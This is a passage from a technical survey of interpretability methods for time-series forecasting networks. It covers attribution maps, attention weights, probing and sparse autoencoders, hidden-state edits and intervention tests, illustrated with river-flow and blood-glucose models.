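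Ranking the same integrated-gradients scores in two ways gave different results in a masking test on a network that predicts deaths from intensive-care records. When points were ranked by the absolute value of their scores, masking the top 10% left 97.4% of predictions unchanged. When the ranking kept the signs, so that the masked points pushed the prediction in the same direction, 85.5% were unchanged.

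Jang and colleagues proposed removing the points one at a time and adding up the size of every change, so that a higher total is better. Integrated gradients scored 0.342. Extrmask, a time-series method that learns which points to mask, scored 0.204, and FIT and WinIT scored 0.02 or less. Their own method, TIMING, which applies integrated gradients while leaving random stretches of the series intact, scored 0.366. But on a synthetic dataset with known informative points, the mask-based method ContraLSP had higher precision than integrated gradients and a recall of 0.851 against 0.433, so an auditor cannot choose a method from the ranking on a single test.

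The two ways of testing can also contradict each other. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) hid simple shapes, such as a pulse or a wave, in noise and trained networks to tell two classes apart. They scored the maps by their overlap with the hidden shape and by the effect of masking. Maps for one class scored higher on the overlap test in seven of eight datasets, while maps for the other class scored higher on the masking test in six of eight. Correlations between the two tests ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

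Part of this disagreement may be legitimate, because a network can recognise a step in a series from its edge alone. But on real data, where nobody knows the right answer, researchers usually have only the masking test. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) found that the test's results also varied between classes on four other datasets.

Those tests all involved classification. In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, Kechyn (2026) trained one forecasting network on 174,685 series of grocery sales and tested SHAP-based scores on 30 of them. Masking inputs in order of their scores changed the forecasts faster than masking them in random order, by an average of 0.22 on the test's scale. But the standard deviation across series was 0.24, so the scores were probably little better than random for some products. An auditor explaining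 a particular forecast should run the test on that forecast.

Kechyn also found that adding up SHAP scores could hide an input that the network used. For a product that was almost always on promotion, the total score for promotions could be close to zero. Kechyn instead reveals groups of inputs in a fixed order and records how much each group changes the forecast. These contributions always add up exactly, but they depend on the order. In the rainfall example with a zero baseline, whichever input comes first gets 0 and the other gets 6.

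*GRAIL* (2026) scores whole regions of a series instead of single steps and uses a generative model to replace what it removes with realistic values. It outperformed twelve other methods on all its datasets. When the regions were given in advance, the correlation between a region's score and the effect of removing it ranged from 0.66 to 0.92. The test removed regions in the same way as *GRAIL* does, which probably helped it. *NVExplain* (2026) presents its smooth maps of weather forecasts as better than the scattered ones from TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for sequences. Smooth maps are easier to read, but they can still be wrong.

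Higgs and colleagues had a better standard for comparison because they knew the equations behind their data. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz system, three equations that produce chaotic motion and that meteorologists often use as a test case. The network's forecasts were almost perfect, with an R² of 0.9999. They could then apply the formula for each type of attribution directly to the Lorenz equations and compare the result with the network's scores.

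When the network and the physics were scored with the same formula, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 for every method but one. When the formulas differed, such as attributions from the network against plain gradients from the physics, the correlation fell to between 0.19 and 0.33. Much of the disagreement between methods therefore comes from the different quantities they compute rather than from calculation errors.

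For most methods, the attributions matched the physics worst in the stable regions, where the network forecast best. Small errors do not grow there, so a network can forecast well even if its sensitivities are wrong. The mismatch comes from the network, not the attribution method, and an accuracy score would not reveal it.

The same comparison is possible for weather models, because meteorologists can calculate the gradients of their physical models. Higgs and colleagues report that Tian and colleagues (2026) did this for GraphCast, a neural weather model, and found that it overestimated the effect of moisture by a factor of about ten. Comparing gradients is more informative than a heat map alone, but it requires a physical model the auditor trusts.

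### Attention weights as explanations

A transformer's attention weights seem to explain its forecasts without extra analysis. Each weight sets how much a time step counts when the network averages over the input window, so a large weight looks like evidence that the step was important. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a forecasting network that Lim and colleagues published in 2021, is built around this idea. According to Kechyn, one part of the network assigns weights to the input variables and another has attention weights designed for people to read, so users can see which variables and periods the network weighted most heavily.

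The case for using these weights is that the network uses them to compute its forecast. Nobody has to choose a baseline or invent an unrealistic series, and reading the weights takes almost no computation. They can also reveal broad patterns, such as most of the weight falling on the same day of the previous week.

But an attention weight does not measure the information it multiplies. A step with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.01 contributes 0.009 to the average, while a step with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 contributes 0.5. If two neighbouring steps have the same value, the network can split the weight between them in any way without changing the result. The weights are never negative, so they also don't show whether an input raises or lowers the forecast. In the Temporal Fusion Transformer, recurrent layers process the series before the attention step, so the vector for Tuesday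 may already contain information from Monday.

Researchers disagree about how much these problems matter, according to *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, which cites both sides of a 2019 dispute about language models. Jain and Wallace showed that very different weights could often give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the existence of other weights does not prove the actual ones are meaningless.

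Direct tests of attention weights as explanations give mixed results. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation Systems* (2026) used a score on which −1 is best and +1 is worst. On one dataset, attention scored +0.93 for a plain transformer, so it ranked the inputs almost backwards, but −0.75 for another transformer, BERT4Rec. Integrated gradients scored below −0.9 in every setting where the benchmark applied it to BERT4Rec and a similar model. These networks recommend items rather than forecast physical quantities, but the result is enough reason to test a network's attention weights before relying on them.

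### What an auditor can conclude from a map

A map is most useful for finding things to test, such as the word "portable" on the chest X-rays. A low score is weaker evidence, because the score can be split between correlated inputs, and positive and negative scores can cancel out. An auditor who suspects that a river model relies on the calendar should therefore test it by changing the date, even if the date's score is zero.

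A map is also not a reliable guide to what would happen if an input changed. Suppose a model predicts crop growth from irrigation x as 4x − x², because too much water harms the plants. At x = 3 the predicted growth is 3, so with a baseline of zero both integrated gradients and Shapley values give irrigation a score of +3, but raising x to 3.5 lowers the predicted growth to 1.75. At x = 4 the predicted growth and the score are both zero, but cutting x to 3.5 raises the predicted growth to 1.75.

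Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no rule based only on such scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing at telling whether raising an input will raise the output. The theorem concerns the worst case, so the scores may still be informative for a particular network, but an auditor cannot tell from the map alone whether they are. Plain gradients are reliable for very small changes, but not for large ones.

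A map also shows only which inputs the model relies on. Kechyn notes that a large score for promotions means the network relies on the promotion signal, not that promotions cause sales. Similarly, a high score for January's snow does not show that the network has learned how snow melts, because the network may be using snow as a sign of a cold region.

A report that includes a map of input scores should state the method, the baseline and how the method replaces missing values, because readers need these details to reproduce or interpret the scores. Retraining the network a few times shows whether the map is stable, and scoring whole periods, such as a month of rain, leaves less credit to be divided arbitrarily between neighbouring days. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, rather than using a map, to answer questions about the effect of a change,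 such as a larger insulin dose.

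## Reading what a network stores in its hidden states

Attribution scores do not show what intermediate quantities a network computes from its inputs. A river-flow LSTM, for example, usually has no input for soil moisture, but it may build an equivalent in its memory because a storm produces more flow from wet ground than from dry ground. To find such quantities, researchers use a probe to search the hidden state for one they have named in advance, or a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden state into many parts that they then try to name.

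### Soil moisture in a river-flow LSTM

In *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks* (2022), Lees, Reece and colleagues trained one LSTM to predict river flow in 669 British basins. Its inputs were daily precipitation, temperature and potential evapotranspiration (the water that would evaporate if the ground never ran dry), plus 21 fixed attributes of each basin. The network received no data on soil moisture or snow depth. After training, they ran it over the record again and saved its cell state, a vector of 64 numbers, for each basin and day.

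Their probe is a linear regression on those vectors:

ŝ = β₁c₁ + β₂c₂ + … + β₆₄c₆₄ + b

Here c₁ to c₆₄ are the cell values and ŝ is the estimated soil moisture. Fitting the probe changes only the weights β and the constant b, not the LSTM. The fit minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights, which pushes the weights of uninformative cells to zero. All basins share one set of weights because Lees and colleagues expected a general concept of soil moisture to take the same form in every basin.

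Earlier work, such as *NeuralHydrology* (2019), compared single memory cells with the snow and soil stores of a conceptual model. But an LSTM can spread a quantity across several cells. If soil moisture equals the difference between two cells, neither cell has to resemble it, yet a probe with weights of +1 and −1 recovers it exactly.

Lees and colleagues took the true values from ERA5-Land, a reanalysis that reconstructs past soil and snow conditions by running a land-surface model on weather data. The median correlation across basins was 0.85 for the top 7 cm of soil, 0.90 for 7–28 cm, 0.89 for 28–100 cm and 0.77 for 100–289 cm. A separate probe for snow depth reached 0.84 in the 33 basins where more than 5% of precipitation falls as snow.

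These correlations measure whether the estimate rises and falls at the right times, but not whether its average level is right. In basins with unusually wet or dry soils, the probe tracked the changes in moisture but got their average level wrong. Adding a separate constant for each basin largely corrected this, as did replacing the linear probe with a small neural network. The neural network's success suggests that the cell state contains the average level in a form that a linear probe cannot extract.

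The reanalysis is itself the output of a model, so Lees and colleagues also trained a probe on satellite estimates of surface soil moisture. The median correlation fell to 0.64. But the satellite and reanalysis data correlate with each other at only 0.50, so the lower score may be due more to the data than to the LSTM.

### What a probe score has to beat

Soil in Britain is usually wet in winter and dry in summer, so even an estimate that captured only this seasonal cycle would correlate with soil moisture. Lees and colleagues ran two controls. In one, they trained the probe to predict a basin's soil moisture from another basin's cell states. In the other, they shifted the cell states by 180 days.

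| Soil depth | Matching cell states | Another basin's cell states | Cell states shifted by 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The scores fell in every case, so the cell state does contain information about the particular basin and day. But the score with the wrong basin was still 0.76, so much of the 0.90 comes from weather that British basins share. The controls also omit a simple baseline, a running total of rain minus evaporation. This total might also correlate well with the target, because ERA5-Land calculates soil moisture from weather similar to what the LSTM receives. A probe on the LSTM would have to score higher than this baseline to show that the network had computed anything more.

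Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026) made this kind of comparison in *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?* for Toto, a foundation model that forecasts monitoring data from computer systems. They trained linear probes to classify series by four labels. For comparison, they trained other models to do the same from the raw data and probed a copy of Toto with random weights. The scores below are averages over five splits of the data, and a perfect score is 1.

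| Label | Probe on Toto | Best model on the raw data | Probe on Toto with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling interval | 0.766 | 0.633 | 0.547 |
| Type of metric | 0.545 | 0.498 | 0.398 |
| Domain (application, infrastructure or database) | 0.484 | 0.482 | 0.362 |
| Number of variables | 0.471 | 0.961 | 0.250 |

The sampling interval was clearly easier to read from Toto's hidden states, and the type of metric was slightly easier. The hidden states gave no advantage for the domain and were much worse than the raw data for the number of variables. Without the other columns, a reader might have concluded from the first three scores that Toto had learned all three properties.

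Many probing studies use artificial series, because the researcher then knows the true value of every property. *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* (Pandey, Neog and Jajoo, 2025) used such series to probe every layer of two foundation models, Chronos and MOMENT, for seven properties: dependence on the previous value, a sudden change of level, a random walk, a mixture of frequencies, a wave whose speed varies, a trend and a change in variance. Most were readable by the second layer and became little easier to read after that, although changes in variance became easier to read in deeper layers. Mixtures of frequencies and waves of varying speed were the hardest to read.

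Real series combine several such properties, and the probes did worse on these combinations. A probe trained on pure trends, for instance, lost accuracy when the series also contained something else. Pandey and colleagues also found that adding the hidden vectors of two pure series gave a vector pointing in almost the same direction as that of the combined series. The two findings are compatible because vectors with a large common component point in similar directions even if they differ in the small part that carries the slope. An auditor should therefore test a probe on data like those the model will process in use.

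### Sparse autoencoders and superposition

A probe can find only what a researcher thinks to look for. A sparse autoencoder has no named target. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state x from a longer vector z, most of whose entries are zero. Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, used this version:

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

TopK keeps the 64 largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the vectors b to make the rebuilt state x̂ as close as possible to x. In Mishra's study, x had 1,024 entries and z had 8,192. Each entry of z is called a feature and has its own direction in the hidden state. The autoencoder represents every hidden state as a combination of at most 64 of these 8,192 directions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something recognisable, such as a sudden jump in the series.

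The reason for using more features than dimensions is the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network can represent more features than its hidden state has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, a state of two numbers can hold three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only one feature is active at a time, the state shows which one. But all three features affect the first number, so that number has no single meaning. A vector z with three entries can give each feature its own entry.

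Mishra trained autoencoders at six points in Chronos-T5-Large, a version of Chronos with 710 million parameters. To label the autoencoders' features, Mishra ran artificial series with known properties through the model and checked which features responded to which property. This labeled 17% of the 49,152 features. In the middle of the encoder, the part of the model that processes the history, 1,024 features responded to upward jumps and 45 to seasonality. In the encoder's last layer, seasonality was the most common label, with 1,439 features.

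Mishra then tested whether the features affected the forecasts by setting one feature to zero, rebuilding the hidden state and running the rest of the model. Mishra measured error with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome and is lower for better forecasts. CRPS rose in all 392 tests. In the middle layer the median increase was 1.26 and the largest was 38.61, so a few features mattered far more than the rest. Mishra concludes that every feature tested is causally relevant and that Chronos relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on periodic patterns.

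The results for the last encoder layer cast doubt on the first conclusion. Removing any one of 200 features there raised the error by almost the same amount, 2.37 on average with a standard deviation of 0.03. But when Mishra removed the features cumulatively, the error barely changed, going from 3.59 to 3.58. If the forecast needed the information in each feature, removing 200 should have raised the error much more than removing one. Most of the 2.37 probably comes from replacing the real hidden state with an imperfect copy, which happens whichever feature is removed. In a smaller run, removing 64 features from this layer lowered the error from 3.62 to 2.73. Mishra suggests that these features help on other kinds of data but not on the electricity-transformer data in the test.

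The evidence for the middle layer is stronger because the effects differed widely between features and removing 64 features raised the error from 2.61 to 25.32. The conclusion about abrupt changes is less secure because it depends on which labels are common in that layer, where about three-quarters of the features have no label.

Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, studied a much smaller network, a one-layer version of the patch-based transformer PatchTST. It forecast about as well as the published three-layer version on several standard benchmarks, but somewhat worse on road traffic and one of the electricity-transformer datasets. Yıldırım trained autoencoders with half and four times as many features as the probed layer has dimensions, then replaced the layer's values with the autoencoders' reconstructions. If the layer held many features in superposition, the larger autoencoder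 should have preserved the forecasts much better than the smaller one. The average difference was only 0.214%. Multiplying each of the ten most active features by five also barely changed the forecasts.

Yıldırım claims only that a transformer can forecast these benchmarks well without superposition. This is compatible with Mishra's results, because Chronos is a far larger model trained on many kinds of data. The experiment also covered only one type of layer. The finding is a reason to try a small network or a linear model first. Yıldırım points out that simple linear models do well on the same benchmarks, perhaps because the data contain little that needs a more complex representation.

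Recognisable features are weak evidence by themselves. Yıldırım cites Heap and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders to extract seemingly interpretable features from transformers with random weights. In *TSAE*, Liu and Xie (2026) therefore propose separate tests of whether an autoencoder rebuilds the hidden state accurately, whether a feature follows a measurable property such as slope or volatility, and whether removing that feature changes the forecast. Their own autoencoder, designed for time series, rebuilt PatchTST's hidden states more accurately than four standard types on all four datasets. It did not consistently outperform them at matching features to physical properties, so good reconstruction did not guarantee meaningful features.

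### Comparing what a probe reads with how the forecast responds

A quantity can be present in a hidden state without affecting the forecast. Suppose the state consists of two numbers, a and b, where a equals the slope of the series and the forecast depends only on b. A probe can read the slope perfectly from a, even though a has no effect on the forecast. Mavani and colleagues found signs of this in Toto. They replaced some or all of the hidden state of calm series with that of a series about to become erratic. The probe's estimate of future spikes rose as intended, but the forecasts were no more erratic, on average, than when the replacement came from a randomly chosen series. The random series differed in other ways too, so the comparison is rough.

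Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Parameters*, measured the gap much more precisely in nine foundation models. They generated series from thirteen equations, such as a straight line or a damped wave, and added noise to each series. They call the numbers that govern an equation, like the slope of a line, its dynamical parameters. The main comparison covers seven equations with one parameter each, giving 63 combinations of model and parameter.

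Yang and colleagues first measure representation accessibility. They use a linear probe to estimate the parameter from the hidden state, then compute the correlation r between the estimates and the true values. Noise limits how well anyone could estimate the parameter, so they divide r by r*, the correlation that an ideal observer would achieve. This observer sees the same history but also knows the equation and details such as the noise level. A ratio near 1 means that the probe does about as well as the observer.

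The meaning of a high probe score depends on the parameter. The slope of a line is a weighted sum of the measurements, so a linear probe can read it from the raw series, and finding it in a hidden state shows only that the network has preserved it. For the damping rate of a wave, a linear probe does no better than chance on the raw series but very well on the hidden states, so the network must have transformed the data in a way that makes the rate linearly readable.

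The second measure, forecast response, comes from matched pairs of series. Yang and colleagues generate two series with the same equation, starting conditions and random noise, and change only one parameter. Because everything else is equal, the difference between the two futures is entirely due to that parameter. They then give the model both histories and compare the difference between its two forecasts, Δŷ, with the true difference, Δy:

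u = ⟨C(Δŷ), C(Δy)⟩ / ‖C(Δy)‖²

C subtracts the average over the forecast period, so only the shape of the change affects u. The angle brackets mean multiplying two series step by step and adding up the products. In the denominator, both series are C(Δy). Suppose one history rises by 0.10 per step and the other by 0.12, so the gap between their futures widens by 0.02 per step. If the gap between the forecasts widens by 0.01 per step, u is 0.5. If it narrows by 0.01 per step, u is −0.5, which means the model responds in the wrong direction. Yang and colleagues average u over many thousands of pairs and divide the average by the score of an ideal forecaster that knows the equation.

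Accessibility exceeded 0.95 in 42 of the 63 combinations, but the median response across all 63 was only 0.46. In 20 of the 42 highly accessible cases the response was below 0.5, and in five of those 20 it was negative. The results for the slope of a straight line show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Model | Accessibility of the slope | Forecast response to the slope |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 3 | 0.372 | 1.01 |
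| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.999 | 0.92 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.999 | 0.91 |
| Toto | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| Moirai | 0.998 | 0.12 |
| Sundial | 0.999 | 0.11 |
| Time-MoE | 0.999 | −0.45 |
| TTM-R2 | 0.998 | −0.69 |
| Timer-XL | 0.999 | −0.82 |

The last three models tend to forecast a fall when a series is rising, and the steeper the rise, the steeper the forecast fall. This is wrong for a straight line, though it may be reasonable for many real series, which often return to their average. In these three models, a probe could distinguish the straight-line series from those of the twelve other equations in 87% to 96% of cases, so a failure to distinguish the type of series does not explain the error.

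TimesFM 3 has the opposite pattern, with the lowest accessibility and the best response. When a series has a strong trend, the model subtracts a fitted straight line before the data reach the transformer, then adds the extended line back to the forecast. The slope bypasses the hidden states that Yang and colleagues probed, so a low probe score does not prove that a model ignores a quantity. When they switched this step off, accessibility rose to at least 0.998.

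Some of the gap depends on how Yang and colleagues define a correct response. If they keep the average shift between the two forecasts instead of subtracting it, the median score before normalisation rises from 0.42 to 0.84. The models often get the overall level of the change roughly right but its shape wrong. A forecast that repeated the last measurement would do the same for a trend, since the steeper series also ends higher. The ideal forecaster also has an unfair advantage, because the models must infer the equation from a noisy history.

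Weak forecasting ability explains another part of the gap, but not all of it. Among the 49 combinations in which the model beat a simple baseline on ordinary forecasts, the median score before normalisation was 0.64, and five combinations still responded in the wrong direction.

Yang and colleagues also added artificial trends and waves to real data on electricity transformers. The median correlation between the probes' estimates and the true values was 0.94, yet the overall response was −0.50 for trends and 0.36 for waves. For the strongest trends, the response varied with the background series, from −0.62 on the transformer data to 0.71 on weather data and 0.89 on electricity consumption. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a response measured on one dataset will hold on another.

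### Editing the hidden state

A weak response could have two causes. The later layers might be unable to produce the right forecast from any nearby hidden state, or they might be able to but never receive the hidden state they need. Yang and colleagues separated the two by editing the hidden state directly. They first calculated the Jacobian J, a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each entry of the hidden state on each step of the forecast. They then looked for a small edit v that would produce the correct change Δy, by minimising

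‖Jv − Δy‖² + λ‖v‖²

where the second term penalises large edits. Finally they added a scaled version of the edit to the hidden state and ran the rest of the network, because the Jacobian is only an approximation.

The edits worked in all 63 combinations, with a median score of 1.00 and a remaining error of about 6% in the shape of the change. The later layers can therefore produce the right response, and the fault is in how the hidden state changes when the input changes. Yang and colleagues compared that natural change with the needed edit and found that the two pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a median cosine of 0.028 (1 would mean the same direction). In the example with two numbers, a steeper input changes a, but the forecast responds correctly only if b changes.

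They also report that 99.6% of the natural change, measured by its squared length, lies in directions that have no immediate effect on the forecast. Almost any change would lie mostly in such directions, because the forecast has only 16 steps and the edited states typically have thousands of dimensions. The forecast change that the Jacobian predicts from the natural change is a better measure, and its median score was only 0.28.

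Yang and colleagues used the right answer to calculate the edits, so the edits' success does not show that the network had stored that answer. With thousands of numbers to adjust and 16 forecast steps to match, an edit can probably produce many different forecasts, including wrong ones. Yang and colleagues also say that the edits do not establish that the model naturally uses these directions.

In a harder test, a linear model trained on other series predicted the edit from the original hidden state alone. These predicted edits had a median score of 0.58, compared with 0.23 for applying the average edit to every series. The hidden state therefore contains some of the information needed for the right response. In a smaller test on 16 combinations, the score fell from 0.59 to 0.16 when the parameters lay outside the linear model's training range.

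The same smaller test included an edit along the direction from which the probe reads the slope, which is the obvious way to try to make the network represent a steeper one. This edit was almost useless for changing the forecast, with a median score of 0.03.

TimesFM 2.5 is a simpler example of why the final layers matter. Its two output layers receive the same hidden states, but one is trained to predict the median and the other the mean. The median layer's response to the slope was 0.92, and the mean layer's was 0.65. A probe on the shared hidden states would give both layers the same score.

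### What probes can contribute to an audit

Lees and colleagues conclude that their LSTM gets "the right results for physically plausible reasons". They argue that training shaped the cell state only to reduce errors in river flow, so soil moisture would not be there unless it helped. The network therefore probably uses soil moisture in some way, but this does not show that its predicted flow rises by the right amount when the soil is wetter. Yang and colleagues' results show that such a response can be weak or even reversed. A good probe score on ordinary data is also little evidence of how a network behaves in extremes. A different river-flow LSTM, tested in *HydroTuring* (2026), failed every test that moved its inputs outside the training range.

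Probes are more useful for tracing errors. An auditor can compare a probe's daily estimates of snow depth with snow surveys, much as they would compare the simulated snowpack in a physical model. The auditor would first need to check that the probe is accurate in the basin being studied, because a mismatch could come from the probe rather than the network. Probes are easy to add, since they leave the network unchanged and need only a record of the quantity for some places and dates.

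Probes are also useful after a response test has failed. If a forecast barely reacts to a steeper trend and no probe can find the slope in any layer, the network may have discarded it early, and the developer should look at the input processing. If a probe can easily read the slope, the developer should look at the later layers or the training objective. Comparing models by probe score can also help, but only where the scores differ. For the frequency of a wave, models with higher accessibility also tended to respond better, with a rank correlation of 0.92, although even the best response was only 0.64.

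Probes do not give users a reliable way to correct a network. If a hydrologist measures 20 mm more water in the soil than the probe estimates, they cannot enter the new value, because the LSTM has no variable for soil water. They could edit the hidden state instead, but the result for edits along the probe's direction suggests that this may do almost nothing. In the one-reservoir model with k = 20 days, the hydrologist can add the 20 mm directly to S, which raises the outflow by 1 mm per day.

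## Testing how a black-box model responds to changed conditions

An intervention test changes one input and compares the forecast's response with a known effect. It needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so an auditor can run it even when a vendor keeps the weights secret. Yang and colleagues' test with matched pairs of artificial series is one example.

### How to run an intervention test

The procedure has five steps:

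1. Choose a change and write down the response it must produce. This can be a direction (more insulin lowers glucose), a range of sizes, or no response at all (a storm cannot affect the river before it falls).
2. Run the model twice, once on the original record and once on a copy that differs only in the chosen input.
3. Subtract the first forecast from the second and compare the difference with the expected response.
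4. Repeat the test in different states, seasons and places, and score each group separately, because errors in opposite directions would cancel in an average.
5. Run the same test on a model with correct physics and on one with a deliberate fault. If the first fails or the second passes, the test itself needs fixing.

The one-reservoir model with k = 20 days can give an expected range. If 10 mm of extra rain falls on one day and evapotranspiration stays the same, outflow rises by 0.5 mm the next day and by a total of about 9.5 mm over 60 days. A real basin loses some of the extra water to evapotranspiration, so an auditor could accept any total increase between 0 and 10 mm. If a network predicts an increase of 12 mm, it violates conservation of mass, and if it predicts a decrease of 1 mm, its response is in the wrong direction.

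*HydroTuring* applies this approach in a benchmark of 37 tests for river models, 18 of which compare two or more runs. One test warms or cools the air by 3°C and leaves the rain unchanged. To pass, a model must predict lower flow with warming and higher flow with cooling, each changing by at least a tenth of the change in potential evapotranspiration. The benchmark also includes 18 reference models with exact physics and 59 with deliberate faults, for checking the tests.

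Tests need repeating because a faulty model can pass by luck. One of the faulty models caps runoff at 25 mm a day, yet a test with very large storms detected the fault on only 6 of 10 randomly generated weather records. The benchmark therefore runs each test on at least three records, and a model must pass on all of them.

A publicly released flood-forecasting LSTM failed 6 of the 11 applicable tests. In the warming test, its predicted flow changed in the right direction on all five records, but by too little on three. On one record, the flow fell by 0.088 mm for each extra millimetre of potential evapotranspiration, compared with 0.20 mm for a simple reservoir model. The response became stronger when the testers also updated the basin's fixed climate attributes to match the warmer weather. An auditor who changes the daily temperature must therefore decide whether to change the basin's average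 temperature too.

The basin and its weather were artificial, and the testers had to estimate some of the LSTM's usual inputs. Some failures may therefore come from unfamiliar inputs rather than from a wrong learned relation between temperature and flow. *HydroTuring* acknowledges that its tests cannot always distinguish these two causes.

Like other tests of a whole model, an intervention test covers only the conditions tried and does not locate the cause of a wrong response. If nobody knows the right answer, altering the inputs shows only how the model responds, not whether the response is correct. *Capabilities of Deep Learning Models on Learning Physical Relationships* (2021) used hypothetical inputs in this way to explore what a river-flow LSTM had learned.

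### Why an accurate forecaster can get an action wrong

Suppose that, over the next hour, every 10 g of carbohydrate raises a patient's glucose by 30 mg/dl and every unit of insulin lowers it by 20 mg/dl. The patient always takes one unit per 10 g. A 60 g meal with 6 units then raises glucose by 180 − 120 = 60 mg/dl. Three models fit this patient's records perfectly:

| Model | Formula for the change in glucose | 60 g meal with 6 units | 3 units without food |
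|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × grams − 20 × units | +60 | −60 |
| B | 10 × units | +60 | +30 |
| C | 1 × grams | +60 | 0 |

Only model A correctly predicts what happens after a dose without food. Model B forecasts well because, in these records, a dose is a reliable sign of a meal.

More records of the same habits would not distinguish the three formulas, because every such meal fits all of them. A single insulin dose taken without food would rule out B and C. But people often take corrective doses when their glucose is already high or rising, which is another reason insulin and rising glucose appear together.

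An intervention test would expose B and C, because the auditor can remove the meal from the input even if the patient never skipped it. But the training data don't determine the response to that input, so a retrained network may fit the records equally well and respond differently. The auditor therefore has to repeat the test for every version.

### Two glucose networks with similar accuracy

In *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023) found this fault in a real network. They trained two LSTMs on six weeks of one patient's glucose readings, insulin doses and meals, and tested them on the last ten days of the record. One network received the raw doses and meals. The other first passed them through a fixed layer that used standard absorption curves to estimate the insulin still active and the carbohydrate not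 yet absorbed.

The raw-input network had a slightly lower root-mean-square error than the other network, at 21.43 versus 21.67 mg/dl for forecasts 30 minutes ahead and 33.16 versus 33.45 mg/dl for 60 minutes. Choosing by accuracy alone would therefore have favored the network whose SHAP scores indicated that insulin raised the forecast, while in the other network insulin mostly lowered it.

SHAP scores are not a reliable guide to the effect of a change, so a second experiment is more informative. Prendin and colleagues used each network to recommend corrective doses. If glucose was above 180 mg/dl two hours after a meal, a program tried several doses in the network and chose the one with the lowest cost:

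J = (predicted glucose − 120)² + 10 × dose²

If a network predicts that insulin will raise glucose that is already too high, any dose increases both terms, so the program recommends none. With the raw-input network, the program made no recommendations in any of the experiment's five post-meal periods. A physiological simulator fitted to the patient's data then estimated the effect of following the advice. The median share of time spent between 70 and 180 mg/dl was 60.9% without advice or with the raw-input network, and 80.7% with the 30-minute version of the other network. Neither network's advice caused low glucose.

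This small experiment used one patient, whom the researchers chose for unusually complete records. The program acted only on high glucose, so the fault only made it withhold useful insulin. A program that also acted on low glucose could have recommended insulin to raise the patient's glucose.

Other researchers have found the same reversal. *The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management* (2023) reports that a deep-learning glucose simulator learned that insulin raises glucose overall. *The Driver-Blindness Phenomenon* (2025) cites work by Zou and colleagues in which even hybrids with physiological equations made this mistake when trained only to reduce forecast error.

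In *From Prediction to Practice*, Namazi and Shakeri (2026) ran a larger intervention test on simulated patients. Each pair of runs shared the same patient, history and future meals and differed only in the future insulin plan. They trained the forecasters on the ordinary behaviour of a simulated insulin controller, which gives more insulin when it predicts high glucose. They then multiplied background insulin delivery by factors from 0 to 4 and compared the forecasts with the simulated glucose four hours later. Several forecasters predicted the wrong direction of change in more than 90% of cases.

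Some models did better at predicting the direction of change after a single extra dose, but the doses they selected often still had a higher simulated risk than the best option. Choosing a dose also requires predicting the size of the effect accurately. DLinear's glucose forecast could not respond to insulin at all, because the model predicts each series only from its own past.

Namazi and Shakeri also tested the forecasters' low-glucose warnings on data from four clinical trials. With a target of two false alarms a day, the forecasters gave at least 15 minutes' warning for 49.5% of episodes that began within half an hour of an insulin dose and 67.6% of other episodes. This is consistent with the forecasters handling insulin badly, but episodes soon after a dose may also be harder to predict. The simulated training data contained only the controller's usual behaviour, so it is still unknown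 whether training on randomly varied doses would correct the forecasters' responses.

### River flow in a warmer climate

Hydrologists generally expect a river's yearly flow to fall if the air warms and precipitation stays the same, because more water evaporates. Sungwook Wi and Scott Steinschneider first tested whether an LSTM predicts this decline in 15 Californian basins with up to 4°C of warming. The LSTM predicted past daily flow better than three physical models. But under warming it predicted more total flow in 6 basins, while the physical models predicted less in all 15. In the Feather River basin, the physical models predicted 16 to 26 mm less yearly flow per degree of warming, while the LSTM predicted slightly more.

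More varied training data largely removed this fault. An LSTM trained on 531 basins across the United States predicted more flow in only 27 of them, about 5%. Some of those increases may be correct, because 17 of the 27 basins have at least a little permanent snow or ice that could melt. The wider training set included warm basins, from which the network could learn how cooler ones might behave after warming.

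A model's response to changed conditions can be in the right direction but the wrong size. Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, tested this with 4°C of warming in the Great Lakes region, using models trained on 141 basins and checked on another 71. In those 71 basins, the LSTM was much more accurate than physical models with parameters borrowed from nearby basins, with a median Kling-Gupta efficiency (1 is perfect) above 0.71, compared with 0.54 to 0.58 for the physical models.

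The experiment used two formulas for potential evapotranspiration, which give similar values in the historical climate. The Hamon estimate depends mainly on temperature, so it rises steeply with warming. The Priestley–Taylor estimate rises less because it also depends on radiation, which changes little in the experiment. A model that has learned how potential evapotranspiration affects a river should therefore predict less water loss under warming with Priestley–Taylor than with Hamon.

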